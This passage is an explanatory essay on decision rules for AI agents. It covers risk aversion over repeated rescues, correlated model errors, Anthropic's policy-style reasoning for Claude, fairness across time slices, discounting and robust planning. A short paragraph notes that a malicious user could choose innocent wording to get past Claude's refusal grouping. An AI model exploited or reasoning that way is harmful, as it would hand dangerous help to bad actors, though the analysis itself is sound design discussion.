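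Choosing accident 2 over accident 1 saves either two more people or one fewer. This is Samuelson's bet with a life in place of each $100, so repeating it 100 times gives the same odds. Always choosing accident 1 saves 100 people. Always choosing accident 2 saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is again about 0.04%. Thoma's figure of less than 0.5% is correct but makes the risk sound larger than it is.

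She also considers a version in which accident 2 has only a 34% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is 1.02, so the expected-value rule still favours accident 2, but it is even harder to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain. Repetition helps much less here. Over 100 rescues, always choosing accident 2 has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing accident 1, and over 1,000 the chance is still about 33%. It falls to 1% only after about 27,000 rescues. A national regulator might oversee that many, but a small manufacturer might not.

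Her other example is a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two people in it comes up in the next lane. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of killing anyone | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Number killed if the worst happens | 1 | 2 |
| Expected deaths in one case | 0.003 | **0.002** |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 cases | 300 | **200** |
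| Chance of more than 250 deaths in 100,000 cases | 99.8% | **0.7%** |

Thoma gives the same 0.7% for changing lanes. She puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths from staying in lane at less than 0.1%, but an exact calculation gives about 0.14%. The difference doesn't affect her argument. If the two dangers are independent, the chance that changing lanes would kill more people than staying in lane is about 0.01%.

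### How few cases are enough

Someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300 may get less value from each additional pound, which expected utility theory allows for. But if every life is equally valuable, the theory can't explain the choice of accident 1. Thoma calls the attitude behind that choice *pure* risk aversion. Designers usually exclude this attitude without discussing it. She quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which defines a rational agent as one that maximizes its expected performance.

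Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* does allow pure risk aversion. A gamble with two possible outcomes is worth

worse outcome + *r(p)* × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome. With more outcomes, the agent adds a similar term for each further improvement. Ordinary expected value sets *r(p)* = *p*. A cautious agent might use *r(p)* = *p*², so that a 50% chance counts for only 25%. Accident 2 is then worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, which is less than the one life at accident 1. The result changes when the agent decides several cases together.

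| Rescues decided together | Always accident 1 | Always accident 2, expected value | Always accident 2, with *r(p)* = *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | **1.5** | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | **3** | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3 | **4.5** | **3.09** |
| 100 | 100 | **150** | **142** |

Scores in bold beat accident 1. The agent has the same attitude to risk in every row, but its choice reverses when the number of cases goes from two to three. A user who faces a risk every week may therefore have the same reason as a designer to be nearly risk neutral. Thoma accepts this for risks that individuals run very often, and limits the conflict she describes to choices that are rare and serious for the user.

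The lane change is a weaker example of reasonable caution. Staying in lane limits the loss to one death but is three times as likely to kill someone. With weightings of the form *p*ᵏ, staying is better under Buchak's formula only if *k* is above about 480. An agent that cautious would value a 99% chance of a benefit at less than 1% of the benefit. Drivers may still prefer to stay in their lane, but probably for another reason, such as not wanting to steer into someone.

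### The user, the designer and the people at risk

Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take. Thoma sees this as a good argument for adopting the user's point of view, because a liberal society often handles such disagreements by letting people decide for themselves. Some writers already want self-driving cars to have personal ethics settings, and a risk setting would be a natural addition. If designers don't know a user's attitude to risk, they could choose the most cautious one that is still reasonable.

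Responsibility can also be a reason to favour the user. German law, for instance, makes individual users liable for damage caused by parking-distance systems. It seems unfair to blame users for a choice that makes sense only as part of a package of thousands. Users may also have to watch the harm happen and live with the memory.

One argument for taking the designer's point of view is that whoever writes the software is making a single choice that covers all the cases. To imitate a cautious user, a designer would have to disregard the nearly certain extra deaths. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that because chance partly determines which owner's car ends up in a dangerous situation, all the owners should bear responsibility together. Thoma thinks this reasoning could equally make the manufacturer responsible. But the designer's point of view also gives companies and governments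 control over decisions that individuals used to make.

People who object that a compulsory setting is paternalistic assume that the choice belonged to the user, which is the point in dispute. Even if users and designers share responsibility, someone must still decide whether to program the agent for one case or for all of them.

In some cases users would agree to a common rule anyway. If everyone's car protects its own passengers at any cost, everyone may be worse off than if all the cars were more considerate. In Thoma's examples, however, one car's choice doesn't affect the outcomes that other cars face, so a risk-averse user gains nothing, as a decision-maker, if everyone else's car is risk neutral.

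But that user is also a possible victim. Suppose accident 1 has one victim and accident 2 has three, and a resident is equally likely to be any of the four. Always choosing accident 1 gives the resident a 25% chance of rescue, and always choosing accident 2 gives a 37.5% chance. Being cautious doesn't justify choosing the lower chance, because the resident faces only two outcomes, rescue or no rescue. By the same reasoning, each of the three people at risk in the lane-change case has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in lane and about a 0.07% chance if it moves.

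This argument seems to me stronger than the one from totals because it doesn't need thousands of cases. But it depends on people being equally likely to occupy each position. Someone in a remote area, where most accidents have a single victim, could reasonably object to a rule that usually sends the team elsewhere. The argument also doesn't apply when users bear the risk themselves. If a trading agent is investing one person's savings, that person's attitude to risk should count for much more.

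### When the cases fail together

The near-certainty of a better total depends on the cases being independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a faulty map makes every attempt at accident 2 fail. Otherwise each attempt succeeds with probability 5/9, independently of the others. Any single attempt still has a 50% chance of success, because 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

| 100 rescues, always accident 2 | Independent | 10% chance of a shared fault | All succeed or all fail |
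|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Chance of saving fewer than 100 | 0.04% | 10% | 50% |
| Value with *r(p)* = *p*² | 142 | 128 | 75 |

More cases wouldn't reduce the 10%. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two cases (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always match), the average result of *n* cases varies as much as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The faulty map produces a correlation of 1/9, so 100 rescues are worth about 8 independent ones, and even a million are worth fewer than 9.

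Accident 2 still has the higher expected value in every column, so a designer who is already risk neutral has no reason to change. But the correlation weakens the argument meant to persuade everyone else. With the shared fault, the moderately cautious agent still prefers accident 2, by 128 to 100, but it returns to accident 1 if all the rescues succeed or fail together.

A fleet of cars running the same software could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the 0.1% risk of changing lanes is an average of two possibilities: a 90% chance that the software works well and the risk is 0.05%, and a 10% chance that it misjudges speeds and the risk is 0.55%. The expected number of deaths in 100,000 cases is still 200, but now there is a 10% chance of about 1,100 deaths, compared with 300 for staying in lane. Thoma's designer settles all 100,000 cases at once, but a designer could instead release the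 software gradually and check the early results. In 10,000 lane changes, the faulty version would cause about 55 fatal crashes and the good one about 5.

Buying models from several developers may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* evaluated more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

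Shared inputs can make AI systems fail together more often without much change in their average performance. Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, asked eight AI systems to repair corrupted records. When all eight received the same corrupted version of a record instead of separately drawn ones, the average failure rate rose only from 59.2% to 59.9%, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The study didn't meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, so these figures are better used as an illustration than as an estimate.

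Models can also fail together just because some questions are hard. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) found a median agreement of 0.498 between models after correcting for chance. After adjusting for question difficulty as well, the typical remaining correlation was −0.018. The timing of hard cases is therefore important to a designer. Hard cases scattered through the year can be almost independent, but a snowstorm makes thousands of driving decisions hard on the same day.

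The package argument also assumes that a loss in one case doesn't affect the others. Suppose each attempt at accident 2 has a 1% chance of permanently disabling the only rescue team, while accident 1 has no such risk. If the team always chose accident 2, then over 100 such choices it would make about 63 attempts on average and save about 95 people. Always choosing accident 1 would save 100. Expected value therefore favours accident 1 for the package, even though it seemed to favour accident 2 by 1.5 to 1 in a single case. The single-case calculation was wrong because it left out the later rescues.

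Finally, a designer doesn't have to impose one policy on everybody. If a tenth of the dangerous encounters involved cars with a cautious setting, expected deaths would rise from 200 to 210, compared with 300 if all of them did. Society might accept ten extra deaths to respect drivers' views about risk but reject a hundred, and a comparison between two uniform policies leaves out the mixed option.

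### A thousand people send the same message

Anthropic applies the designer's point of view to its Claude models. In the January 2026 text of Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people write to Claude. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic thinks it is probably fine to explain which chemicals to keep apart.

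The right policy depends on the stakes as well as the number of bad actors. According to Anthropic, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to other users is large.

Imagining 1,000 users sending the same message does not change the decision of an agent that maximizes expected value, because it multiplies the benefits and the harms by the same number. The exercise helps an agent that would otherwise settle on the most plausible reading of a message and ignore the rest. If each sender has an independent 0.1% chance of misusing the answer, the chance of at least one misuse across 1,000 replies is 63%, which such an agent could overlook by treating the risk from each reply as zero.

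The constitution also covers effects that a single conversation would not reveal. Anthropic describes Claude as being in an "unusually repeated game", in which dishonesty that might seem harmless in one exchange, such as a white lie, can damage trust in all its other conversations. Nudging millions of people towards an opinion could affect a whole society, even though nudging one person matters little. These harms do not average out over many cases as independent risks would, which is a reason for more caution when choosing a policy.

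Anthropic wants Claude to respect a person's decision to do something legal but very dangerous to themselves, and it lets businesses and users adjust many of Claude's default behaviours within set limits. This is a sensible answer to the moral proxy problem because it gives the most weight to users' own attitudes when they bear the risk, and to the whole population of senders when other people bear it.

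Someone still has to decide which messages count as the same. Suppose 1,000 people ask about dangerous gases. Of these, 990 ask what to avoid mixing, and one of the 990 is malicious. The other ten ask for step-by-step instructions, and four of the ten are malicious. Suppose also that Claude refuses any group of requests in which more than 1% of the senders are malicious. If it treats all the messages as one group, it answers everyone, because only 0.5% of the senders are malicious. If it groups them by wording, it refuses the ten. Separating them is justified because the wording is evidence of what people want. Anthropic draws the same distinction and asks Claude to be more hesitant about the step-by-step request. But a malicious user who knows this can choose the innocent wording.

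Thinking in policies also means that a misjudgement can affect everyone who sends a given message. If Claude underestimates how many of them are malicious, it may make the same mistake a thousand times. Anthropic says that Claude need not act as "the last line of defense", because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have independent safeguards. Those safeguards help only when they catch messages that Claude gets wrong.

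## Dividing lives and plans into time slices

After deciding whose benefits count, a designer must also decide over what period to count them. Suppose a program distributes food to two people, Ann and Bob, over two seasons, and the numbers are ration sizes.

| | Ann | Bob | Lowest total | Lowest single season | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 8, then 2 | 2, then 8 | **10** | 2 | **20** |
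| Plan D | 4.8, then 4.8 | 4.8, then 4.8 | 9.6 | **4.8** | 19.2 |

Maximin over people selects plan C, because each person gets 10 in total instead of 9.6. If each *time slice* (here, one person's season) counts as a separate item, maximin selects plan D, because nobody's ration falls below 4.8 in any season. Maximizing the sum selects C either way.

Dividing by season shows that each person has a bad season under C. The changed verdict is appropriate only if a bad season still matters when a good one makes up for it.

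Sometimes people can solve the problem themselves by lending. If Ann lends Bob 3 in the first season and he repays her in the second, both have 5 in each season, and plan C is better than D for everyone in every season. The hard cases involve things that nobody can lend or store, such as health or freedom from pain.

### Whole lives or single moments?

Most philosophers who value equality compare whole lives. Dennis McKerlie challenged this in *Equality and Time* (1989). He imagined a feudal society in which one caste dominates the other, and the two swap places every twenty years. Everyone's life contains the same amount of power and subjection, so there is no inequality on the whole-life view. Kappel, in *Equality, Priority, and Time* (1997), quotes a similar case from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One man is healthy, rich and loved for forty years while another is a sick and lonely beggar,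 and then their situations reverse for the second half of their lives.

McKerlie described an alternative that adds up the inequality between people at each moment. *Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017) compares both views with a third, which compares people at the same age. The table applies simple versions of all three to pairs of people whose lives have four stages.

| Two lives | Gap between whole lives | Gaps at the same moment, added up | Gaps at the same age, added up |
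|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 10, 10) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 0, 0) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both (1, 2, 3, 4), but one born a stage later | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If equality is judged moment by moment, two people who swap places are as unequal as two who never do. The third case, where two people have exactly the same life but different birth dates, also counts as unequal. Galanis and Veneziani therefore prefer to define the ideal of equality by comparing people at the same age. But by that definition, there is nothing wrong with a city where everyone has a comfortable youth and a miserable old age. They reply that a minimum standard for every age would explain what is wrong there better than equality does. Temkin concluded that each view is plausible in some cases and implausible in others.

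The best argument for comparing whole lives is that when two people swap places, neither has grounds for complaint. In *Non-Egalitarianism*, Huemer (2003) points out that someone about to enter a world where this happens would have no selfish reason to prefer either position. Neither person is worse off than the other overall, and they can't both be victims of the same unfairness. He adds that if one person has a dental appointment at 10:30 and another at 11:00, the second has a reason, on the moment-by-moment view, to move theirs so that both suffer at the same time, which seems absurd.

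Comparing people over their whole lives also makes it possible to account for personal responsibility. Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, notes that two people may have unequal resources today because they made different choices earlier, which a comparison of their present resources alone cannot show.

The best argument for time slices is that a surplus at one time doesn't always make up for a loss at another. Cass imagines a society that denies free speech to old people, which gives the young more influence, so everyone has equal influence over a lifetime. Extra influence at 30 doesn't compensate someone for being denied free speech at 70. Cass also compares two lives by how autonomously a person can live, on a scale from 0 to 5. A life that scores 2 in its first half and 3 in its second has the same total as one that scores 5 and then 0, but a person living the latter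 has no autonomy for half their life.

This argument doesn't require comparing people at the same moment. McKerlie's *Priority and Time* (1997) describes a view that gives extra weight to helping people when they are badly off, whether or not anyone else is better off at the time. This view favors saving a painkiller for one person's severe pain next year over using it on another person's milder pain today. It also gives nobody a reason to reschedule a dental appointment. Maximin over time slices is an extreme version of this view, so Huemer's objection doesn't affect the case for plan D.

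Another problem is how long a slice should be. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure shows in her doctoral thesis that the choice of length can change who counts as worse off. Suppose person A has a level of 8 for ten years and then 2 for ten years, while person B has 3 and then 5 over the same periods.

| | First decade | Second decade | Average over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 8 | **2** | 5 |
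| Person B | 3 | 5 | **4** |

B has the lowest figure if each slice lasts twenty years, but A has it if each lasts ten. Dividing the decades into years could reverse the answer again. Bidadanure concludes that a whole life is the least arbitrary unit for distributing goods. She instead attributes the wrong in the caste example to the domination itself, which is objectionable while it lasts even if everyone has a turn.

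Gosseries (2023), in *Complete Life Equality, Sufficiency And Efficiency*, would guarantee basic needs at every age and otherwise compare whole lives, which seems sensible for many practical purposes. In the food example, a guaranteed ration of 2 or less leaves plan C in place, while one of 3 rules it out. The length of a slice still matters, but the kind of need can now determine it, since a person can go without a new coat for a year but not without water for a week.

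### Why a fair agent needs a memory

A whole-life view is hard to apply halfway through a life. In Huemer's example, the first half is already over and someone must choose between two second halves. The table adds the lowest figures to show what maximin would recommend.

| | First half, already over | Second half | Lowest level in the second half | Lowest whole-life total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | A has 100, B has 50 | A has 50, B has 100 | 50 | **150** |
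| Option 2 | A has 100, B has 50 | A has 100, B has 60 | **60** | 110 |

Maximin selects option 2 when applied only to the future and option 1 when applied to the past and future together. Huemer uses the example to object that egalitarians in general would have to recommend different second halves for what looks like the same choice. An egalitarian who compares whole lives can answer that the right choice for the second half depends on the first half, which determines who has fallen behind. But an agent can act on this answer only if it remembers the first half.

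Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, develop this idea for AI agents. They imagine distributing 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months and then 20,000 a month to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but the first plan leaves B without any for two months. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four ways of timing an assessment of fairness:

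- *Long-term fairness* considers only the end of the process.
- *Periodic fairness* checks at regular intervals.
- *Anytime fairness* checks after every step.
- *Bounded fairness* checks when some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

Designers must also choose how to score fairness at each check. If the score is the running total of whichever country has received less, the two plans compare as follows.

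| Time of assessment | Scores for A first, then B (thousands) | Scores for equal monthly shipments (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 40 | 40 |
| Periodic, every two months | 0, 40 | **20, 40** |
| Anytime, with steps of one month | 0, 0, 20, 40 | **10, 20, 30, 40** |
| Bounded, once 60,000 doses have arrived | 20 | **30** |

Maximin sometimes needs running totals to distinguish between choices. Suppose a shop bakes one doughnut at a time and can't divide it. Someone gets nothing each time, so maximin applied to each step separately would rate every choice equally. Applied to running totals, it favours giving the next doughnut to whoever has had the fewest.

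The shop's server therefore can't choose fairly just by looking at who is standing at the counter. Alamdari and colleagues prove which fairness scores an agent can track with a fixed amount of memory. The score must have a finite number of possible values, and a machine with a finite number of internal states must be able to work it out by reading the history one step at a time. A record of whose turn it is meets both conditions, unlike a total that can grow forever, although an agent with a limited task can usually store its totals anyway. Periodic fairness also requires a counter, so the agent knows when the next check is due.

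The FairQCM training method lets an agent learn more from each experience. After the agent gives someone a doughnut, the method calculates what the result would have been if the earlier totals had been different, and the agent learns from those imagined cases too. In a simulation with five customers and 100 doughnuts, FairQCM scored higher on fairness than agents that stored the same totals but didn't learn from imagined cases. It also beat a neural network that had to learn what to remember. FairQCM did best again in a simulated bank that had to lend equally often to two groups and earn a 10% profit. The bank had only four applicants, so this result doesn't show how well the method would handle thousands.

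### How far back to look

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for calculating the fairness of a hiring or fraud-detection agent from the record of its decisions between a starting time and the present. One of the framework's measures is the gap in acceptance rates between two groups. Someone has to choose the starting time, and that choice can greatly change the measured gap.

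| | Group 1 hired | Group 2 hired | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 of 100 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 |
| Second year | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 |
| Both years | 82 of 110 (75%) | 28 of 110 (25%) | 49 points |

The company's hiring looks perfectly fair in each year but very unfair over the two years together, because it hired far fewer people in the second year, when most of group 2 applied. This gap may result from when people applied and not from how the company treated anyone, so the longer record isn't automatically better. But if the company had encouraged group 2 to wait until the second year, only the longer record would show the effect. Cimpean and colleagues also record group membership by date, because an applicant may move into an older age group before applying again.

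Periodic checks raise the same difficulty for systems that correct unfair decisions automatically. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) designs "fairness shields" that override some of an agent's decisions to keep the gap between groups within a limit, while interfering as little as possible. One way of building the shields does not always produce periodic fairness, as a counterexample in the thesis shows.

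### The length of a step

Adding up benefits avoids the reversal between plans C and D, but an agent that maximizes expected value can still change its mind when a designer divides time differently. Planning programs usually give less weight to later rewards. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the standard formula, the *discounted return*:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

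Here *r*ₜ is the reward after *t* steps and γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1. The agent maximizes the expected value of this sum.

Suppose an agent discounts rewards by a factor γ of 0.9 per time step and can have 100 now or 115 in a year. With one-year steps, the later reward is worth 103.5 now, so the agent waits. If a programmer changes the step to half a year and leaves γ at 0.9, the agent discounts the later reward twice, to about 93, and takes the 100.

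| Length of a step | Discount factor per step | Present value of 115 in a year | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.9 | 0.9 × 115 = 103.5 | Wait |
| Half a year | 0.9 | 0.9² × 115 = 93.15 | Take 100 now |
| Half a year, corrected | √0.9 ≈ 0.949 | 0.9 × 115 = 103.5 | Wait |

The correction is to raise the old factor to the power *h*, where *h* is the length of the new step divided by the length of the old one:

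new factor = γʰ.

If the yearly discount factor is 0.9, the monthly factor is 0.9 to the power 1/12, or about 0.991. For example, if 0.9 is the chance that a project survives a year, its chance of surviving each half-year must be about 94.9%, because the chance of surviving both halves has to be 90%. The discount factors for the parts of a year must multiply to give the factor for the year, just as the probabilities of a state's parts must add up to the probability of the state.

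The programmer must also adjust any reward that arrives at every step. A reward of 10 at the start of every year, forever, has a present value of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. A reward of 5 every half-year, with the corrected factor, is worth about 97.4, slightly less because half of each year's reward actually arrives six months later. With the uncorrected factor of 0.9, the value falls to 50, although the agent still receives 10 a year.

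Shorter steps require more computation. Grand-Clément notes that the work most planning algorithms need grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step. That ratio is 10 for yearly steps, about 19.5 for half-yearly steps and nearly 3,500 for daily ones. A designer who lowers the discount factor to speed up the calculation also makes the agent more short-sighted.

Discounting affects fairness scores too. In the doughnut experiment, Alamdari and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per doughnut, so fairness after the hundredth doughnut counted only 0.6% as much as fairness after the first. Huemer sees no rational reason to value a benefit less just because it comes later, and anyone who agrees would need another justification for such a steep discount.

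### One worst case or a new one at every step

Time slices have a less obvious effect on agents that plan for the worst. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is unknown but lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet pays 1 if the first toss is heads and another 1 if the second is tails. The agent can take the bet or a guaranteed 0.9.

If the chance of heads is *p* on both tosses, the expected value of the bet is *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1, whatever *p* is, so the agent should take the bet. But if the agent assumes the worst separately for each toss, it uses a 0.4 chance of heads on the first and a 0.4 chance of tails on the second. The bet is then worth 0.8, so the agent takes the certain 0.9.

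The second calculation uses two values of *p*, 0.4 and then 0.6, which is impossible if the coin doesn't change. It would be reasonable if the second toss used a different coin and nothing linked the two coins. If the bet paid for heads on each toss, both methods would give 0.8, because the same value of *p* would be worst for both tosses.

Engineers face this problem in *robust planning*. The usual model, a *Markov decision process*, describes a plan as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the current state and action. When those probabilities aren't known exactly, a robust planner works with an *uncertainty set* of possible probabilities and looks for the plan whose worst expected value across that set is highest.

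An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if the unknown probabilities for each situation and action can vary independently of all the others. The name fits the coin example if we graph the chance of heads on the first toss against the chance on the second. The possible points fill a square for two independent coins, but only its diagonal for a single unchanging coin. The diagonal excludes the corner where the bet does worst.

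*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which one shared budget limits how far the whole model may depart from an estimate. Suppose the two chances of heads can differ from 0.5 by a combined total of at most 0.15. The bet is then worth 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so the certain 0.9 is the better choice. With a budget of 0.05, the bet is worth 0.95 and becomes the better choice.

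### Why planners accept the pessimism

Planners often assume rectangular sets even when the unknown probabilities are linked, because this makes the calculation manageable. The standard method works backwards from the last step. It finds that the second toss is worth 0.4 at worst, then adds this to the worst case for the first toss. It keeps the 0.4 but not the value of *p* that produced it, so it can't check whether the same *p* is also the worst for the first toss.

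Another work with the same main title, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), compares how hard the two kinds of problem are to solve. When the uncertainty set is convex (meaning that any mixture of two possible models is also possible), problems with rectangular sets can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with their size. Problems with non-rectangular sets are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them quickly, and the best plan may have to depend on the agent's whole history. The paper also reports Garud Iyengar's result that if the set is rectangular for each situation and action, it makes no difference whether the worst probabilities stay the same or can change each time the agent revisits a situation. The coin bet is different because its two tosses are separate situations, with different rewards, that share one unknown number.

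Some researchers have looked for less pessimistic sets that still allow the backward calculation. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, under one further assumption, all such sets are equivalent to rectangular ones, so this approach gains less than they hoped.

Another advantage of rectangular sets is that the agent doesn't abandon its own plans. Suppose the agent in the coin example assumes a single unchanging *p*, and after the first toss someone will offer 0.45 for the second half of the bet.

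1. Before the first toss, keeping the whole bet is worth 1. Keeping the first half and selling the second is worth 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85. The agent therefore refuses the certain 0.9 and intends to keep the whole bet.
2. After the first toss, the second half is worth only 0.4 in the worst case, because one toss can't rule out any value of *p*. The agent sells it for 0.45.
3. The agent has now followed a plan that it valued at 0.85, after refusing 0.9.

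An agent that assumes the worst again at each toss would take the 0.9 at the start and avoid this. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) finds a similar weakness in stock control models. The manager has only partial information about demand, the uncertainty set is generally not rectangular, and a plan that was best at the start may stop being best later.

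The agent with the unchanging coin could also avoid the problem by committing to its first plan. If it can't commit, it should predict the sale, value the bet at 0.85 and take the 0.9. So pessimism at each step can be the right way to predict what a cautious agent will do later, even when the coin certainly doesn't change.

### Caution per step or per run

The same choice arises when the agent knows the probabilities but wants to guard against bad luck. A common measure of risk, *conditional value at risk*, is the average result in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 10%. Suppose a gamble yields 10 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise. Over two steps, the agent must either take the gamble both times, with independent results, or receive a guaranteed 3 both times.

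| | Worst 10% of each step, added up | Worst 10% of the whole run | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble twice | 0 + 0 = 0 | **9** | **18** |
| Take 3 twice | 3 + 3 = **6** | 6 | 6 |

At each step, the worst 10% of outcomes are all failures. Over the whole run, both gambles fail 1% of the time, and exactly one fails 18% of the time. The worst 10% of runs are therefore the 1% with a total of 0 and another 9% with a total of 10, for an average of 9. The agent gambles if it measures risk per run and refuses if it measures risk per step. As with repeated rescues, independent risks partly cancel out, but an agent that measures each step separately gets no benefit from this.

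Grand-Clément lists risk-averse planning among the models connected with robust planning, and this example shows the connection. Averaging the worst 10% of results gives the same answer as assuming the worst from an opponent who can multiply the probability of any result by up to ten. If the opponent can do this at each step, the chance of failure rises from 10% to 100% both times. If the limit applies to the whole run, the chance of two failures can rise only from 1% to 10%. The other 90% of cases then have one success, so the value is 9. Measuring risk per step therefore corresponds to a rectangular set.

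The per-run agent can also abandon its plan. After the first gamble, the worst 10% of the second gamble's outcomes are still 0, so the agent would swap the second gamble for a certain 3. Before the first gamble, it had turned down a certain 6 and valued the first gamble plus a certain 3 at only 3.

The right measure depends on whether a good step can make up for a bad one. If an agent supplies oxygen to a hospital that can't store it, a surplus on Monday doesn't help on Tuesday, so the agent should limit the risk on each day. An agent investing a pension can measure the risk to the total at retirement, but it then needs a way to keep itself from selling after every bad month.

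## Ways to make an agent's choice robust

Designers have at least five ways to keep an agent's choice from depending on how someone happened to write the list.

| Strategy | What it requires | Splits it withstands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every part a size | A probability, headcount or duration for each part | Both kinds, if the rule adds up values | An ignorant agent may have no sizes |
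| Fix one correct list | A principle for telling relevant differences from irrelevant ones | Both kinds, because no other list counts | The list may have no end, or need data nobody has |
| Act only when the lists agree | A set of reasonable lists and a person to ask | Any split that leads to another list in the set | Often no verdict |
| Average over lists | A weight for each list | Any split, once the lists and weights are fixed | Adding a list changes the average |
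| Refine until the choice is settled | A decision-maker whose choice settles as detail increases | Further splits of the final list | Hard to check that no further detail matters |

Maximin recommends different water plans for different lists of the same 200 residents, so the city's plans show how the strategies differ. West and East are the districts after the boundary is moved. The better figure in each row is in bold.

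| List of parties | Worst figure under plan A | Worst figure under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 6 | **6.25** |
| North; South | **6** | 5 |
| West; East | 4 | **6.25** |
| North; South-west; South-east | 2 | **5** |

### Give every part a size

An agent that adds up service over all residents doesn't have to choose among these lists. Plan B leads by 1,250 to 1,200 on every one, because a merged party's headcount is the sum of its parts' headcounts. The probabilities of states and the durations of time slices add up in the same way. But maximin ignores how many people a party contains, so its recommendation still changes with the list even if the agent knows that South-west has 50 residents.

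A designer who wants to protect the worst-off can instead fix the size of the group to protect, such as the 50 residents with the worst service. On the neighbourhood list, that group averages 2 under plan A and 5 under plan B. Suppose a survey finds that under plan B ten people in North would receive only 1 and everyone else at least 5, while nobody would receive less than 2 under plan A. The group's average under B falls to (10 × 1 + 40 × 5)/50 = 4.2, so this rule still chooses B, whereas maximin would switch to A. The drawback is that ten people can get terrible service without much effect on the choice. A large enough revealing split can also reverse the result. The North–South list gives 6 for A and 5 for B, so splitting it into neighbourhoods changes the choice from A to B.

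An agent deciding under ignorance has no count of its states comparable to the city's count of its residents. A reader commenting on *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* makes this point about Hurwicz's theorem, arguing that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight the outcomes between the best and the worst.

Software that scores options can use similarity to estimate how many near copies each option has, as in the weighted training of reward models. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, do this at the moment of choice. An ordinary model gives an option with score *z* a probability proportional to e^*z*. They divide e^*z* by *c*, the approximate number of near copies on the list, counting the option itself. A group of exact copies then gets the same total probability that a single copy would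 have had in its place.

The method worked fairly well on a small Qwen model that scores each option separately. Adding five paraphrases of a wrong answer cut the model's accuracy from 96% to 57%, and the method raised it to 74%. On Laya, which reads all the options together, five paraphrases cut accuracy from 88% to 56% and the method didn't help. In 32 of 100 questions, the copies had pushed a wrong answer's score above the right one's before the method was applied. Weighting parts by size cancels the effect of a split only if the parts' values don't depend on what else is in the list. Ahmmed and Tuhin therefore trained an add-on to Laya that keeps the options from influencing one another. It raised accuracy with five paraphrases to 74% but lowered accuracy on lists without copies from 88% to 78%. Using the add-on only for lists that contained near copies avoided that loss.

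### Fix one correct list

According to his impossibility theorem, every plausible rule for ignorance depends on the list of states. The dependence would be harmless if there were a non-arbitrary way to draw up the list, and Gustafsson considers two principles that might provide one:

- *Individuation by rational indifference*: two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.
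- *Individuation by outcomes*: two states count as distinct if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them.

The first principle, Gustafsson's, is a variation on Broome's test. The two give different results when a rational person must regard one outcome as neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another. Broome's test counts them as the same outcome because no preference between them is rational, while Gustafsson's counts them as different because rationality doesn't require indifference between them.

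The second principle refers to possible options, not just available ones, because otherwise adding an option could break a tie between two others, which violates expansion consistency. Suppose the only options are (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). If only available options mattered, the last two states would merge, and the Laplace rule would score both options 1.5. Adding (2, 2, 1) would separate those states and change the first two options' scores to 1.33 and 1.67.

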